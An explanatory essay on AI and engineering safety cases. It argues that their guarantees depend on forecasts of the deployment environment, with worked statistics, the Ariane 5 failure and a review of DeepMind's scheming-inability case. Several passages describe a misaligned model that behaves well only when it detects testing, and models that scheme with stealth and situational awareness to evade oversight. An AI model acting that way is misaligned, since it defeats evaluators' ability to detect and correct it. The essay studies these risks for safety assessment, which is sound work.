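# Safety arguments that depend on forecasting the deployment environment

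## Safety arguments and the forecasts inside them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough "for a given application in a given operating environment", in the words of a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it.

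Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, adapted the practice to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They describe a safety case as having objectives (how safe is safe enough), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the arguments are valid). In their illustrative sketch, the system's yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million.

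A guarantee is a narrower claim, proved or statistically derived, that harm or error stays below a stated level if listed conditions hold. A proof that a controller never lets a tank exceed a certain pressure is a guarantee, and so is a confidence bound on a program's failure rate after 10,000 test runs. The writer of a safety case has to connect such results to the deployment environment, which is everything outside the system that affects whether it does harm: inputs, users, attackers, tools, other systems and physical conditions. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) add a time limit in *Safety Cases*. They define a deployment window as the period during which the system operates in its environment, and say that regulators would have to reassess the system before extending the window.

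### The three-step form

Safety arguments of very different kinds have the same skeleton:

1. Tests or proofs show that risk is low under predicted conditions P.
2. Actual conditions Q will be close enough to P.
3. Therefore risk in use will be low.

Step 2, the forecast premise, is a claim about the future of the world outside the system, and the evidence for step 1 does not support it. A developer who runs ten times as many tests learns more about how the system behaves under P, but not whether Q will resemble P.

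Clymer and colleagues use this split in their template for arguing that an AI system is trustworthy. Developers first show that the system behaved well wherever they could evaluate it reliably, then argue separately that it will keep behaving well throughout the deployment window. Clymer and colleagues warn that the second claim could be hard to justify, because the deployment environment may differ from the evaluation environment and rare inputs that were absent from testing may appear in use.

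Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar distinction in statistical terms. A test needs enough trials to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, and its inputs need to match the mix that the system will receive in use. The number of trials can be calculated. If a system produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, there is less than a 5% chance that a run of 299 independent prompts will produce none. But the 1% is the rate for a particular mix of prompts, and a longer run only gives a more precise estimate for that mix.

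Software engineers have a name for the mix. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes over from traditional software reliability the term operational profile, the probability distribution of the requests and operating conditions that occur in use. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on request x and 0 if it does not. Then, with Q(x) as the probability of request x in actual use,

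failure probability in use = Σ Q(x) · F(x),

where the sum runs over all possible requests. The system determines F and its users determine Q, so the same program can be reliable for one person and unreliable for another. Testers who want to estimate this sum have to work from a predicted profile P. In the simplest method they draw test cases at random, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the condition for doing this correctly: each case must have the same probability of turning up in the test as in real operation. Zhao's simple version adds that the draws must be independent, the configuration must stay fixed, and whoever judges the results must judge them accurately.

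The weights in that sum matter a great deal. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Those intervals depend on how customers used the software as well as on the code, so a different set of customers could turn a 5,000-year fault into a five-year one.

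### One failure in 100,000 conversations

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds one failure, a piece of advice that could have injured someone. A somewhat worse system might have produced the same count by luck, so the usual statistical bound is higher than the observed rate. If the conversations are independent and the judging is accurate, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 4.7 in 100,000 for conversations like the ones in the test.

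The developer now wants to claim that next year's users will also see about one failure in 100,000. Suppose all the failures come from questions about combining medicines. These make up 1% of the test, and the chatbot fails on one in 1,000 of them, which gives the overall rate of one in 100,000. Then a pharmacy chain puts the chatbot on its website, and the share of such questions rises to 10%. The overall failure rate rises to one in 10,000, so the expected number of failures in ten million conversations rises from 100 to 1,000, even though the chatbot has not changed and the test result is still correct. Questions that the test left out are a worse problem, since the developer has no failure rate for them.

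So the claim about next year needs a prediction of who the users will be and what they will ask. Both can change quickly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that, among users who gave their age, the share of ChatGPT messages sent by people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points within a year in France and Czechia. Messages about images and other media reached 7.8% of the worldwide total after the company released a new image tool in April 2026. Individual users' habits also change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. A usage profile measured one summer may therefore be out of date by the next, although these figures do not show that failures became more common.

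The pharmacy example involves a distribution shift, a difference between the data used for testing and the data met in use. It also involves a misspecified forecast, in which the predicted distribution or set of possibilities differs from what occurs. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Zhao describes testers who deliberately run failure-prone cases more often than users would, then reweight the results to the frequencies expected in operation. Their test data differ from the data in use, but the estimate is sound if they have the frequencies right. A forecast can also be wrong while the inputs look exactly as they did in testing. For example, a warehouse robot's cameras may deliver familiar images after a new floor coating has made its stopping distance twice what its designers assumed.

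Nobody should expect P and Q to agree exactly. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes that developers of ordinary software can roughly estimate the operational profile from similar products and market research, but can hardly know it exactly before release. Guarantees differ in how much disagreement they can tolerate, and in some cases a formula gives the amount.

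General resemblance between testing and deployment is also not enough, because one difference can matter more than all the similarities. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a deliberately naive safety case that starts from a 50% chance that an AI system is misaligned, meaning disposed to act against its developers' intentions. It assumes that a misaligned system would misbehave on any given input with a probability of 1%, independently each time. After enough clean tests, the probability of misalignment falls below 1 in 20,000. The calculation is correct for a system that acts the same way in tests and in use. But if a misaligned system could tell the two apart and behaved well only in tests, it would pass them too, so clean results should barely lower the probability of misalignment.

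### Four things that get forecast

Some forecasts concern the system's inputs, which may be requests, documents or sensor readings. For example, a developer might expect one conversation in a hundred to be about medicines. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats the resulting misbehaviour rates as predictions that a developer can publish before release and check afterwards.

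Other forecasts are about how people will behave, whether they are users, attackers, operators or business customers. Clymer and colleagues give the example of assuming that "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service" (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model).

The consequences of a system's actions depend on how the world responds to them. A coding agent that deletes an old folder does no harm if, as the agent's designers predicted, no other program reads from that folder.

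Finally, a safety argument needs a forecast of how long conditions will last. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, the software built around a model to extend what it can do. Once improvements reach that amount, the developer must prepare a new case.

One wrong forecast can undermine a safety argument even when its other forecasts are right. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite an experiment by Bean and others in which 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group relying on its usual resources. Some participants gave the models incomplete information, some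 models misread what people told them, and participants did not consistently follow good recommendations. An evaluator who predicted every medical topic correctly could still have been wrong about the outcome if they mispredicted what people would type and what they would do with the answer.

Forecasts of duration can fail for reasons the developer can't control. Many AI applications run on a model that another company maintains, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the supplier may update that model without the application owner having any say. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that recent AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. Engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system leaves service. A team that does this properly can replace one long forecast with a series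 of shorter ones, which are easier to get right, though each still has to hold until the next review.

An inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues use the term, holds that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. If that is true, the mix of requests hardly matters, so the developer doesn't need to forecast it. This is an advantage, since an argument with fewer forecasts has fewer ways to go wrong. But the developer still has to forecast what people will do and over what period. Clymer and colleagues' template requires that the system stay incapable as people modify it during the deployment window, and that the developer's red team (the testers who play the attacker) be roughly as good as real users at finding dangerous strategies.

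### Why the premise is easy to miss

Safety arguments rarely state their forecasts explicitly, and often imply them by calling test data "representative". Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found that the word has no single precise meaning, and that its senses range from "typical" to a proportionate match between sample and population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, review six uses that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller catalogued in 1979. In one, a representative sample is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. In another, it has good coverage, meaning that it includes every relevant group but not necessarily in proportion. A test set with good coverage is useful for finding faults, but its raw failure rate is not an estimate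 of the rate in use. If a tester writes "representative" to mean good coverage, a reader who takes it to mean a miniature may mistake the test set's failure rate for such an estimate.

Kruskal and Mosteller also found writers using the word "representative" without justifying it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give a recent example, a dataset of Wikipedia passages whose documentation calls it "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" but gives no argument for this.

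A sample can represent only a population that already exists, so a developer can randomly sample last year's conversations but not next year's. More generally, the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Mukundan and colleagues add that writing down a probability distribution over possible inputs does not show that future conversations will follow it. One reason they give is that what a user types next depends on the model's last response and on the design of the interface. They do accept that a defensible distribution may be possible for a bounded workflow with a fixed task and a known group of users.

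The choice of test set can also contain a prediction about deployment, usually without anyone having deliberately made it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and reports that 27.0% used convenience sampling (data that happened to be available), while 17.1% used random sampling at least in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures describe the ready-made tests a developer will find, but they do not show how often safety cases rest on poor samples, because most of the benchmarks measure capabilities and their designers did not intend them as safety evidence.

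Real conversations are not automatically a better guide. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examined the Australian part of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and classed 61.1% of them as work-related. OpenAI's own worldwide figure was 37.3%. Some of the gap may reflect Australia rather than how WildChat was collected. OpenAI's data also leave out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. An evaluator who uses either source as the test set is forecasting how much of next year's use will be work-related.

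A forecast is most acceptable in the scope statement, and perhaps easiest to overlook there. The statement may be very short. Reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case found that its scope, "internal deployment", left open which teams would use the model and for what purposes. Even with a fuller statement, the case shows only that the system is safe if certain conditions hold. That claim is defensible whatever happens later. But approving a year of deployment makes sense only if the conditions will hold for that year, so the official who approves it is predicting that they will, knowingly or not.

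Developers of automated vehicles are more open about this. They specify an operational design domain, which is the places, weather, roads and traffic in which a vehicle is meant to drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that this specification is part of the safety claim, not a qualification to add afterwards. A written domain also lets an operator enforce some conditions instead of predicting them. For example, the operator can keep a car inside a mapped district, but must still forecast whether fog will reach that district during a trip.

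## Finding a forecast that a safety case leaves unstated

A reviewer can't assess whether a forecast is right until someone notices that the argument contains it. Reviewers usually find unstated forecasts by breaking the argument into small steps and asking what else would have to be true for each step to hold.

### Drawing the argument

A common notation for safety cases is claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses and explains. A CAE diagram starts with a top-level claim about the system, which the writer breaks into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test result or a proof. Every link needs an argument for why the lower item supports the upper one well enough, and unless the link is a strict deduction, that argument usually needs a side-claim. Reviewers can attach defeaters,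 which are specific reasons to doubt a step.

In prose, the developer of the chatbot that failed once in 100,000 test conversations can put that result next to a claim about next year's users without stating what connects them. A diagram shows the gap between the two, which is filled by the side-claim that next year's conversations will resemble the tested ones. A reviewer can then attach a defeater (a pharmacy chain might adopt the chatbot) and ask what evidence supports the side-claim.

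Diagrams also have boxes for context, such as where the system will run, and some notations have a separate node for assumptions. Readers can at least see a forecast in one of these boxes. But writers have to give evidence for claims and not for context, so a writer who puts "used only by our own staff" in a context box has made a prediction without having to defend it.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want the person who approves a deployment to have a description of the system together with its operating environment, which they call the "system-in-context". That person should be able to predict how the safety case would change if the system's boundary or use changed. Their method also includes prompts for finding defeaters, such as "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system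 boundary?" Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI risk. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests work.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because its engineers had relied on a forecast about its flight path that nobody had rechecked. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement was practically the same as Ariane 4's, especially in its software. Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets, this part kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane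 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it to keep its software in common with Ariane 4's.

While it ran, the alignment software converted the horizontal bias, a number that depends on horizontal velocity, into an integer. A number too large for the integer format would cause an error. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this error, but they protected only four in order to meet an 80% target for the computer's maximum workload. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

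That reasoning held for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal speeds than Ariane 4 early in its flight, and after about 37 seconds the number no longer fitted. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error because its writers had in mind random hardware faults, after which a backup unit can take over. But the backup ran the same software and failed in the same way at almost the same moment. The rocket lost its guidance, veered off course and broke up.

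The case for the unit can be written as three premises: the software had worked on Ariane 4, Ariane 5 would use practically the same software, and the new flight path would keep every unprotected number in range. The first two were true. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's specification, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used such data to check the third premise.

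The supplier tested the unit rigorously, and beyond the environmental conditions expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory, so more of the same testing would not have helped. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The later simulations of complete flights used software stand-ins because in 1992 the project had reversed an earlier decision to include the real units.

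Reviewers had little chance of spotting the premise. The source code did not include the reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the Board describes the assumption as "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The Board recommends that every mission-critical device carry a declaration of its limitations. If the supplier had declared the largest horizontal bias the software could handle, anyone with the planned trajectory could have checked it against that limit. The Board concedes that such errors are hard to detect and that the same reviews had dealt with thousands of other problems.

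### Which assumptions carry a plan

Military planners have a method for finding premises like this one, which RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method and defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. An assumption is important if its negation would significantly change those operations or plans. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the term "load-bearing" for such assumptions.

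The planners then ask which important assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible change within the planning period would make them false. They don't have to say that the change is likely. For each vulnerable assumption they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in its vulnerability. They also plan shaping actions, which are usually meant to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails.

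The premise about the horizontal bias would have met both tests. If the engineers had believed the number could go out of range, they would have had to protect it or switch off the alignment software. A change of flight path was more than plausible because they were building a new rocket. The first computed trajectory for Ariane 5 would have been a good signpost.

There is little evidence on how well the method works in general. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth, and they count this method a success because planners found it useful. Its main contribution to a safety case is the signpost, which specifies what to watch for once the system is in use, because a diagram that identifies a forecast does not include this.

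### The review of Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review by six people that took roughly four person-months in all. They examined a 2025 safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). According to DeepMind, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause such harm. Situational awareness here means knowing what it is and how it is being used, and being able to act on that knowledge. DeepMind then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

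The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, a safety-case method that aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, they then examined the case's scope, built their own model of the system, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases. They aimed to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of people assessing their own work. Bank supervisors ask for a similar practice, called "effective challenge".

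The reviewers found that the safety case did not describe the deployment environment. DeepMind did not specify which teams, tasks or oversight "internal deployment" involved, and the reviewers could not tell whether it meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A mistake inside a research group poses a very different risk from a mistake in software used by billions of people, so without this information nobody can say how much confidence the case needs to provide.

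The case also did not specify what counted as the system. The reviewers drew up a model of a realistic deployment with eleven components, including memory, access controls, monitors and human reviewers, and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model at the core. A model that cannot work out its situation in a test may learn it in use from its prompt, or gradually over many sessions. A claim that the deployed system will lack situational awareness is therefore partly an unstated forecast about what information the surrounding software will give the model.

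DeepMind's demand for exceptional stealth also assumes that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram in the case cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with employees. They give three counterexamples, including a case at the French bank Société Générale that they mention without details. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which was $1 billion for financial losses. The cost of the CrowdStrike failure exceeds it, but Knight Capital's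 loss does not. Even if the assumption were true of people, DeepMind would still have to predict that its staff will supervise AI systems as closely as they supervise one another. The case itself gives reasons to doubt this, including economic pressure to weaken oversight and the volume of AI-written code that people would have to review.

The validity period was not properly justified either. DeepMind expected the case to cover "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but did not tie this to a measurable condition (alert thresholds and regular test intervals also play a part). The case also relies on the absence of capabilities that DeepMind is itself building. Situational awareness, creativity and planning make an AI agent more useful, and stealth also requires the last two. A chatbot benefits from a good model of what other people are thinking. Success in ordinary product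 development will therefore tend to make the premise false. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, which RAND calls a signpost.

They rated the test results as moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment.

The reviewers also praised the evaluations as thoughtful and the argument as clearly presented, and they commended DeepMind for releasing the evaluations openly. DeepMind had claimed inability and so avoided the harder task of proving that the model is aligned. The reviewers wrote that the case was unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters compared with most public justifications for deploying such models. DeepMind had already noted ten of the twenty defeaters on their list.

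The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it as exploratory research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, but a loosely described setting would be a much smaller fault in a research paper. They also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to DeepMind. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it appears not to have published a reply.

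### A case that states its premise

The debate sketch, by contrast, starts by specifying a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. Debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges the argument, and the systems are rewarded accordingly. If it works, it should produce a system that makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases. The setting matters because whether that error rate is safe depends on how much damage a mistake can do.

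Buhl and colleagues describe such a setting inside an AI company. One copy of the system advises researchers but cannot run code. The other does research in a datacentre with no external connection. That copy works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

One of the sketch's four key claims is that this setting is low-stakes, and the claim has its own supporting argument and defeaters. The argument is that sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions in one run, and that the system will not make that many errors. Suppose a run has 2,000 actions and an error rate of one in 1,000, so two errors are expected, and suppose errors are independent (a scheming system's might not be). If sabotage takes 20 errors, the chance of that many is less than one in a trillion. If it takes only three, the chance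 is about 32% at the same error rate. One defeater in the sketch is that training continues during deployment, and a more capable system might need fewer actions to do damage. Another is that the company might not follow its own deployment rules, for which the sketch suggests regular external verification.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument fails in high-stakes settings and is not strong with current techniques, and that the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. It is easier to be this explicit in a hypothetical case, whose writers can design the setting to suit the argument, than in one about a working company. But readers can still learn from these statements what to check when deciding whether the sketch applies to a particular deployment.

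### Does the list of assumptions ever end?

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that where regulation relies on AI evaluations, developers should have to publish the assumptions behind those evaluations and justify them to third-party experts. If the justification is inadequate, they argue, development should stop. They list ten assumptions, three about testing existing models and seven about predicting future ones. One is that dangerous capabilities will appear long enough after their warning signs for evaluators to catch them, which they think nobody can currently justify. None of the ten is directly about who will use the system or under what supervision, so a developer could address them all and still leave "internal deployment" undefined.

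Legislators have since made companies disclose more, though not in this form. Stelling, Murray and colleagues report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing severe risks, including risks from internal deployment. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to supply such frameworks to regulators. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

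An obvious objection to Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is that a list of assumptions could be extended indefinitely. Any safety case also depends on the test computers having calculated correctly and on the company still existing next month. Barnett and Thiergart call their own list "non-exhaustive", and a developer could hide the one important assumption among 500 trivial ones.

RAND's definition of importance suggests listing only the assumptions whose failure would reverse the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues apply a similar rule to gaps in a decision-maker's understanding. The decision-maker records whether the decision depends on each gap. A gap can stay if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, the decision-maker must resolve it, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or not go ahead.

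This is a good rule for shortening a list, but it requires a stated standard of safety. DeepMind's case did not define severe harm, so nobody could say exactly which failed assumptions would reverse its conclusion. The rule can also miss assumptions that matter jointly. If a system has a fivefold safety margin, any single error that doubles the risk stays within the margin, but three such errors together multiply the risk by eight. A reviewer who tests assumptions one at a time would drop all three from the list.

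People also can't apply the rule to an assumption nobody has thought of, and they can apply it wrongly. The Ariane engineers listed seven variables and decided that three needed no protection, but one of those three caused the failure that destroyed the rocket. Their reason for leaving it unprotected depended on an assumption about the flight path that was not on the list. A short list is therefore more trustworthy if it also records what its writers left out and why, so that someone with different knowledge can check their reasons.

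Some components, such as a navigation unit, have a fixed set of inputs, so the supplier can state an acceptable range for each one. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot write a complete list of input limits, because the model accepts almost any text, but can reduce what the list must cover by restricting how the model is used. In the debate sketch's offline datacentre, for example, only the company's own developers submit questions, so the safety case needs no forecast of what the public will ask.

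## How a wrong forecast breaks a guarantee

Two forecasts can look equally wrong, yet one may leave the risk almost unchanged while the other raises it ten-thousandfold. In simple cases, a line or two of arithmetic is enough to calculate the effect, or at least a limit on it.

### Requests that nobody foresaw

Suppose that a share e of actual use is of a kind the forecast left out. The system fails at rate p on the requests its developer tested and at rate r on the new ones. The overall risk is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of request occurs:

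risk in use = (1 − e) · p + e · r.

Suppose a system fails on one in 100,000 requests of the kind it was tested on, and 1% of requests in deployment fall outside the forecast. If it fails on one in 1,000 of those unforeseen requests, its overall failure rate is about two in 100,000, double the tested rate. If it fails on one in 100 of them, the overall rate is about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the tested rate. In that second case, the 99% of requests that match the forecast cause only 9% of the failures, so making the system ten times safer on them would lower the overall rate by just 8%.

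*Available Guardrails* (2026) gives an example with real data from CLINC, a public collection of requests to a virtual assistant. It studies classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. Requests outside the assistant's scope make up 6.25% of the pool used for evaluation but 18.18% of the official test set. When the share of these requests rises to 30% and the rule for answering stays the same, only 75.3% of the classifier's answers are correct. A developer who knows the new shares exactly can reweight the old data to bring that figure back to 93.5%, but the classifier then answers only 45.5% of requests.

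### A limit that holds for any error

A developer usually doesn't know r. A cruder limit works without it and uses the total variation distance between the predicted distribution P and the actual distribution Q. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Failure is an event, so its probability can change by at most the distance d:

risk in use ≤ risk in testing + d.

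*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves a version of this for a program that looks for AI-written text. If the program flags at most a share α of reference documents, it will flag at most a share α + d of documents from a shifted distribution.

The limit is useful for common errors. If the tested error rate is 10% and the distance is 0.01, the error rate in use is at most 11%. But the limit gives almost no protection against rare failures. If the tested rate is one in a million, the same distance allows a rate of about one in 100, which is 10,000 times higher. This worst case can occur because the 1% of use that changed may consist of requests on which the system always fails. The distance measures how much use has changed, but not whether the change affects harmless requests or dangerous ones.

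To keep the limit at two in a million, the developer would have to show that the distance d is at most one in a million, which is rarely possible. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that a small sample from deployment cannot establish a limit on the distance if the documents could be of any kind. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the probability densities of both distributions.

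The distance must also account for everything that affects whether harm occurs. For the warehouse robot on its new floor coating, a distance calculated from camera images alone would be zero, even though the risk of a collision has risen. *Available Guardrails* tested a similar change, in which the mix of requests stayed the same but the correct outcomes changed. Reweighting could not help because the request frequencies did not reflect the change. After a 5% change, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but only by roughly halving the share of requests answered. After a 10% change, the recalibrated classifier answered no requests.

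### When no case becomes much more common

A developer can get a much better limit for rare failures by forecasting ratios instead of differences. If no case becomes more than M times as common in use as it was in testing, the risk grows at most M-fold:

risk in use ≤ M · risk in testing.

If each request's frequency grows at most M-fold, then each term in the sum for the failure probability also grows at most M-fold, and so does the total.

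In the pharmacy example, questions about combining medicines rose from 1% to 10% of use, so M is 10, assuming the mix within those questions stayed the same. The limit is therefore one failure in 10,000. The actual failure rate equaled this limit because every failure came from the kind of question that grew. The total variation distance is 0.09, which gives a limit of about nine failures in 100.

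The factor M also applies to statistical confidence bounds. After the pharmacy arrives, the chatbot developer's 95% bound rises from 4.7 to 47 in 100,000. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) addresses the same problem for protection systems, whose testers may run classes of demand in different proportions from those in operation.

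The ratio limit fails for any case that was absent from testing. If P gives a request zero probability and Q does not, the ratio is infinite and no M can bound it. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018), which proves the M-fold limit for learning algorithms, therefore requires every case in the new domain to lie inside the old one. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) assumes only that most of them do, and adds a separate term for the rest.

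*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses a limit of this form to transfer guarantees about language models from a simple reference distribution to the true one. If ε is the probability of landing outside the region that the reference distribution covers, then

risk in use ≤ M · risk in testing + ε.

Suppose the developer must keep the risk below one in 10,000. If ε is five in 100,000, the missing cases may use up half of that limit. With M equal to 10, the tested rate then has to be below five in a million. If ε were two in 10,000, even a perfect test result would not guarantee that the risk is below the limit.

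### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method that uses past errors to build prediction sets containing the truth at a chosen rate. It makes no assumption about how good the underlying model is. Suppose an electricity company has a finished model that predicts daily demand, and wants a range that will contain the true figure 90% of the time. In the simplest version, called split conformal prediction, the company would:

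1. Take 99 past days that the model did not train on.
2. Record how far the model's prediction was from the true demand on each day.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 40 megawatts. (For n days and a target rate of 1 − α, the rule is to multiply 1 − α by n + 1 and round up.)
4. Predict that tomorrow's demand will be within 40 megawatts of the model's prediction.

The guarantee requires the 99 days and tomorrow to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. If the days are exchangeable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. A poor model gets a wide range, but the range still contains the truth as often as promised. This 90% coverage is an average, however, and coverage could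 be much lower on public holidays, for example.

The assumption of exchangeability is a forecast, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much coverage is lost when it is false. For independent data, the loss is at most twice the average total variation distance between each past case's distribution and the new case's. If each past day is at a distance of 0.02 from tomorrow, a 90% guarantee drops to 86%. This bound allows every past day to have its own distribution. If they all share one, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* shows that the factor of two disappears, so the guarantee drops only to 88%.

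Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which uses the distance between the model's errors instead of between the raw data. If the weather changes without affecting the errors, the company loses no coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives limits that are generally even tighter. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which compares two distributions only by the probability of falling below each threshold.

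These losses subtract from the coverage, so they matter most when the target is strict. With the same distance of 0.02, guaranteed coverage falls from 99.99% to about 96%, and the permitted rate of misses rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 25. Barber and colleagues point out this weakness and offer a multiplicative limit, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the data changed.

The standard method, tested on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999 with a coverage target of 90%, covered 85.2% of cases. On the same data shuffled into random order, which makes it exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%. The shortfall was concentrated in the middle of the period, when the quantity being predicted was noisier, and coverage later recovered. Giving recent data more weight raised average coverage to about 89%.

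Recent data can't help until there is enough of it, though. If each observation gets 1% less weight than the one after it, the guaranteed limit on the loss takes about 300 observations after a sudden change to fall below five percentage points. (Adaptive conformal methods instead adjust the target as errors arrive.)

In another experiment, Barber and colleagues used 1,119 American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote had changed between 2016 and 2020 in the other 1,957 counties. The standard method's ranges contained the true change in 74.3% of those counties. They also write that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a case from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the old data.

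Conformal guarantees for language models can fail even when the users and their questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) varied only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability over possible answers, and the precision of the model's stored numbers. It tested eight small models on a multiple-choice benchmark with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and deployment used the same settings and 63.9% when the settings differed, with a worst case of 50.8%. Some mismatches on other benchmarks and models did little harm or even raised coverage.

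Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold that was meant to keep the error rate below 10%. The rate was 7.8% when the prompts switched to formal academic wording, but 20.3% when they switched to asking for step-by-step reasoning. Someone reading the prompts might well have guessed that both changes were harmless.

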